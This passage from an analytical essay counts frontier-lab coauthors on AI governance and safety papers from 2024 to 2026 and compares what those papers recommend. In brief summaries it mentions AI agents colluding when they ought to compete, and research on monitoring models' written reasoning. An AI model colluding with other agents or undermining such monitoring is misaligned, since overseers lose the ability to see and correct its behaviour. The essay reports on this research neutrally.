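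Yoshua Bengio, the *Science* paper's first author, also signed in the winter between that paper's two versions, so even he was willing to write about government policy with OpenAI employees at the time.

Sastry and colleagues asked for less than either of those papers, though. They described what governments could do "without prescribing specific policies", and they disagreed considerably about which of the options, if any, were desirable. They also discussed the dangers at length, including threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and concentration of power. Their firmest advice was that governments should show restraint, for example by leaving small-scale computing alone and revisiting their controls periodically. A company could let its staff coauthor this paper without appearing to support any particular rule.

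OpenAI and Microsoft employees took a leading part in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., August 2024), which proposed a digital credential that would let people prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, perhaps a government, would give each eligible person only one, so someone running thousands of fake accounts would need credentials from thousands of real people. The holder would appear under a different pseudonym on each site, and neither the sites nor the issuer could link these pseudonyms.

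Only four of the 32 authors (12.5 per cent) worked at frontier labs, three at OpenAI and one at Microsoft. But all three corresponding authors, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and Shrey Jain, were among those four, so that share greatly understates the labs' part in the work. Adler and colleagues wanted governments, technologists and standards bodies to invest in these credentials, encourage their use and re-examine how people verify their identity online. These proposals would require almost nothing of OpenAI or Microsoft as developers of frontier models.

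The third paper, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), dates from shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. In it, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues advised governments on how to run the summits that had begun at Bletchley Park. They recommended annual meetings, a small permanent staff and a bidding system for hosts. They also proposed splitting the summits into two tracks, one for governing the most advanced AI and one for AI's wider public uses. Two of the 30 authors, Don Wallace and Joslyn Barnhart, listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation. Barnhart had also been one of six lead authors on *Frontier AI Regulation*.

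Velasco and colleagues wanted the leading AI companies to join the first track, or at least to have observer status if governments kept membership for themselves. Google DeepMind would then be a member or observer in the discussions that matter most to it. The recommendation is easy to defend on its merits, because the companies know the technology and had already made commitments at the Seoul summit. Twenty-eight of the coauthors had no lab affiliation, although, as in 2023, authorship did not imply agreement with every recommendation. This paper has the smallest share of lab coauthors of the three government-facing papers, but it is also the one where a lab has the most direct interest in the advice.

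### Papers on research and company practice

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, April 2024) is a book-length study of AI systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Of its 57 authors, 52 listed a Google affiliation (35 Google DeepMind, 16 Google Research and one Jigsaw) and five came from outside the company. Two of the coauthors, Allan Dafoe and James Manyika, were later thanked as informal reviewers in the *International AI Safety Report*.

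The study by Gabriel and colleagues ends with recommendations for researchers, developers, policymakers and the public on topics such as privacy, emotional dependence on an assistant and unequal access to the technology. On a strict count, its lab share is 91 per cent, the highest of any paper discussed here. But it is poor evidence about coauthorship between labs and outsiders, because it is much closer to a company document with a few outside coauthors.

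The Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) in February 2025. The paper examines what could go wrong when many AI agents interact. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete, as in a market, may collude. Nine of the 44 authors listed a frontier lab as an affiliation, seven of them Google DeepMind, one Meta and one Anthropic. Most of the recommendations concern research, such as testing agents together instead of one at a time, but the chapter on implications also discusses liability and restrictions on development.

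Hammond and colleagues grouped their authors by size of contribution. Nine of the authors, or 20 per cent, are lab staff, and five of those nine are in the last group, the advisers. Akbir Khan of Anthropic was one of the organisers but did most of that work while at the foundation. Without Khan, the share would be 18 per cent.

Lab staff had a smaller part in two documents that came out of conferences in Singapore. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) followed a meeting on 26 April 2025. It names 113 people, ten of them from frontier labs: four from Google DeepMind, two each from OpenAI and Microsoft, and one each from Anthropic and Meta. Including Dan Hendrycks, who listed xAI as an affiliation, would make eleven. A planning committee of eight, none of them lab employees, wrote a draft and revised it after several rounds of comments from participants.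 Most contributors therefore acted more like reviewers than authors. The text covers technical safety research and explicitly excludes AI policy research.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed in July 2026, after a second meeting in May. Six of its more than 100 contributors were lab staff, two from Anthropic and one from each of the other four labs, compared with ten in 2025. These counts cover only the five American-owned labs and exclude contributors employed by Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Although fewer lab staff contributed, the labs' joint industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, gained influence, as Chris Meserole went from ordinary contributor in 2025 to steering committee member in 2026. A companion report on managing the risks of AI agents drew on what leading developers had told the organisers about their own practice.

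Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, who had coauthored the *Science* paper without lab staff, helped plan both Singapore documents. These included lab contributors and did not recommend specific laws. The 2026 text describes itself as "not a policy document", although its summary calls for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt the best available safety practices.

Lab staff were most prominent in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025). The paper recommended that developers study and invest in monitoring the written reasoning that AI models produce, and consider how their development decisions affect the ability to monitor it. Of its 41 authors, 23 (56 per cent) listed a lab affiliation: 11 Google DeepMind, six OpenAI, five Anthropic and one Meta. The three senior authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.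 The two first authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were then at the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit Apollo Research, respectively. Both later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them and another coauthor, Jasmine Wang, in October 2026.

This paper also committed its authors more firmly than *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose 2023 disclaimer allowed any author to disagree with any claim. Korbak and colleagues stated that their paper represented the views of the individual authors, and disclaimed only their institutions' endorsement. So 23 lab employees, including DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg, personally endorsed advice to their own employers.

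### The eight papers compared

The table counts each person once and includes all parts of Google. In the two Singapore documents, "authors" means everyone named as a contributor, planner or writer.

| Date | Paper | Authors | Lab coauthors | Lab share | Mainly asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sastry and colleagues | 19 | 5 | 26% | Government policy, set out as options |
| April 2024 | Gabriel and colleagues | 57 | 52 | 91% | Company practice and research, some policy |
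| August 2024 | Adler and colleagues | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | Public investment and technical standards |
| Early 2025 | Velasco and colleagues | 30 | 2 | 7% | Changes to how governments run the AI summits |
| February 2025 | Hammond and colleagues | 44 | 9 | 20% | Research |
| May 2025 | *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | 113 | 10 | 9% | Research |
| July 2025 | Korbak and colleagues | 41 | 23 | 56% | Company practice and research |
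| July 2026 | *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Over 100 | 6 | About 5% | Research |

An average of the shares would mean little because it would depend almost entirely on whether the Google study was included. The last column is more useful, since it shows that none of the eight papers recommends a particular law for frontier developers or considers the case for licensing them, which *Frontier AI Regulation* had treated as a serious option.

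### Two papers without lab coauthors

Two other candidates are not in the table because they have no lab coauthors. One is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), which argues that independent experts with access to confidential information should verify frontier developers' claims about safety and security. None of its 48 authors listed a frontier lab as an affiliation. It allows an unusually close comparison with *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 paper on much the same subject. Brundage also led that paper, and 15 of its 59 coauthors were from labs.

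The newer proposal would demand far more of companies. Auditors would examine a company as a whole, including the models it uses only internally, its protection against theft and how it makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues defined four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, rely heavily on what the company tells them, while auditors at the highest, which is not yet feasible, could rule out serious deception. They recommended the first level for frontier AI generally and the second, with deeper access, as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They also wanted policymakers to set up a body to oversee the auditors and to include audit requirements in public purchasing, particularly in health and defence.

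A lab's managers might well have refused to let an employee sign this paper, but the authors had an equally good reason not to ask, since lab employees' signatures would add little to a proposal for independent scrutiny of labs. They insisted that auditors be free of commercial influence, and proposed waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and audit firms in either direction. Brundage was also working at AVERI by then, so his immediate colleagues were not lab employees.

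Former lab staff account for part of the change from 2020. Sastry, Brundage and O'Keefe coauthored the paper on computing power while at OpenAI, and Adler coauthored the one on personhood credentials while there. Scott Emmons coauthored the monitorability paper while at Google DeepMind, six months before the auditing paper. All five coauthored the auditing paper with other affiliations or as independents. If they had kept their old jobs, the lab share would have been 10 per cent.

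The other paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), is closer to legislation. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote it for the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. It lists 23 leaders, writers and advisers from Stanford, Berkeley, Harvard and the Carnegie Endowment, and nobody from a frontier lab. As with the EU Code, the absence of lab employees is weak evidence of what they would have been willing to write.

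### Whether coauthorship changed subject

The sample partly fits the idea that lab staff moved from regulation to technical safety, which would make their names rarer on papers addressed to governments but still common on others. Their share of the names on the three government-facing papers fell from 26 per cent to 12.5 and then to 7. A few months later, it was 56 per cent on the monitorability paper, which mainly addressed developers. The decline is a very weak trend, because the three papers had different organisers and subjects. But their content also fits the idea, since the government-facing papers that lab staff signed after February 2024 concerned online identity and the format of summits, not what a government should require of a frontier developer.

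Lab staff were already heavily involved in technical papers before 2024. They made up 62 per cent of authors on the May 2023 model evaluation paper, which was also aimed mostly at developers, and a similar 56 per cent on the monitorability paper. It is therefore more accurate to say that one kind of coauthorship continued while the other declined than that effort moved from one to the other.

The author lists suggest that policy researchers mostly did not take up technical subjects. Several of them left, and technical colleagues went on writing about their own field. None of the seven lab staff who coauthored *Frontier AI Regulation* appears as a lab coauthor on the papers about research and company practice. Brundage and O'Keefe coauthored the computing paper and then left OpenAI. Barnhart coauthored the summit paper. Hadfield worked on the multi-agent report, but from Johns Hopkins University.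 The monitorability paper's lab coauthors were largely technical researchers and research leaders.

No Anthropic employee coauthored any of the three papers addressed to governments. OpenAI staff coauthored two, and two Google DeepMind employees coauthored one after Google had raised concerns about SB 1047. This doesn't support the idea that opposition to the bill discouraged lab staff, since Anthropic's employees should then have stayed more active than others. OpenAI staff last appeared as coauthors in August 2024, which fits the bill's timing but fits Brundage's departure and the break-up of the AGI Readiness team that October equally well.

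The explanation would be wrong if lab staff have coauthored a paper since 2024 proposing binding duties for their employers. None of these eight papers does this, but a search for prominent titles could easily miss a short policy brief by one lab employee and two academics.

### What the larger counts measure

A systematic count avoids the problem of choosing papers by hand. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, the largest such count bearing on AI governance, covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers come from the same five frontier labs and six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington. The study found "surprisingly little" coauthorship between the labs and the universities, and some evidence that the number of published papers fell across the board between 2023 and 2024, most steeply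 at Google DeepMind.

This fall is in all published research on generative AI, so it does not confirm the decline in coauthored governance proposals. The authors suggest that Google DeepMind was holding back papers for competitive reasons, which later reports of its publication rules also indicate, and that it had shifted from pure research to its Gemini products. Neither cause has much to do with proposals for regulation, so a company could publish fewer papers on model design and the same number on policy.

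A second difficulty is that they define governance broadly. The 1,178 papers they counted as governance include both policy work and technical work on safety and reliability, so the total would not change if a company replaced ten papers on licensing with ten on testing.

They searched the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as a database. For every other company, they relied on the database alone and kept papers whose title or abstract contained terms such as "language model", "generative model" or "transformer". None of these terms appear in the abstracts of Google's study of AI assistants and the multi-agent report, so the search would probably have missed two of the papers in the table that have the most Google DeepMind authors.

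The finding about coauthorship also covers only the six universities, and nobody on the paper about computing power listed any of them as an affiliation. Its academics came from Cambridge, Oxford, Toronto, Montréal, Georgetown and Harvard, and several other authors came from think tanks. The paper would therefore add nothing to the count of company–university collaboration, even though it has five OpenAI coauthors. The companies apparently did write with other outsiders. Counting by fractional authorship reduces the corporate total in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* from 2,157 papers to 1,527, so on average people outside the five companies accounted for roughly 29 per cent of the authorship.

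*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses a much narrower definition. It covers only technical research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 80 such papers between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training, 19 about working out what happens inside a model, ten about reliability in unusual situations and nine about safety tests. The other 11 covered five smaller topics.

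These figures show what the companies' safety researchers preferred to publish. Delaney and colleagues think commercial incentives partly explain this preference, since training a chatbot on human feedback makes it both less offensive and more useful to customers. But their count leaves out policy papers and technical work in support of governance, and it gives only one total per topic for the whole period, so it cannot show that staff moved from policy to technical research.

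Delaney and colleagues also included a paper only if a company had published it on its website or its first author worked at one of the three companies. This rule works well for finding a company's own research but poorly for finding collaborations. They found no company papers on safety among multiple AI agents up to July 2024. In February 2025, seven Google DeepMind employees coauthored a long report on that subject, but the first-author test would have missed it because its first author, Lewis Hammond, worked at the Cooperative AI Foundation.

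*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) gives yearly figures on collaboration for AI research as a whole. Maganur and Kejriwal used a language model to sort AI preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) by their authors' types of institution. They found 4,623 papers with both academic and company affiliations in 2023, 6,412 in 2024 and 7,441 in 2025. Total output grew faster, so their share fell from 21 per cent in 2023 to 17 per cent in 2025.

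The share of papers that the model could not classify rose from 28 to 37 per cent over the same period, which may explain the apparent relative decline. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these unclassified papers by hand for each year, and 30 per cent of the 2025 sample were mixed. If the samples are representative, the mixed share of all papers was about 25 per cent in 2023 and 28 per cent in 2025. With only 50 papers checked a year, that difference could easily be chance. The safest conclusion is that collaboration between universities and companies grew about as fast as the field.

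Coauthorship between academics and company staff started from a low level. A paper with many authors is likely to include both groups even if people choose their coauthors at random, so Maganur and Kejriwal compared the actual share of mixed papers with the share that chance would produce. If a fraction *p* of all authors are academics and the rest work in industry, the chance that a paper with *k* authors includes both is 1 − *p*<sup>*k*</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With 80 per cent academics and four authors, for example, this is 59 per cent. The ratio of the actual share to the expected share was well below one in every major subfield they examined, which means that the two groups worked together less than chance would predict.

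Their data cover every kind of company and every topic in AI, so frontier labs and governance papers make up only a tiny part. But the data make it less likely that companies in general stopped writing with academics after 2023, since that should be visible in tens of thousands of papers, and it isn't. Any decline in coauthored governance proposals therefore probably has causes specific to the frontier labs, to the subject or to the people who organise such papers.

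### Individual signatures in 2025

Some lab employees publicly asked for binding limits on AI after 2024, but as signatories rather than coauthors. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Its signatories included Wojciech Zaremba, a cofounder of OpenAI, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, and Ian Goodfellow, a researcher at Google DeepMind. A month later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and strong public support. Its signatories included Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI.

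Both texts went further than any of the papers in the table. They were also very short, and signing them required neither research nor a company's approval of a draft. Zaremba signed the red lines call two months after coauthoring the monitorability paper, which made recommendations to developers but not to governments. His case may not be typical, because a cofounder has more freedom than most employees, but it shows that someone at a lab could support international limits on AI and still coauthor, under the company's name, only a paper about what developers should do.
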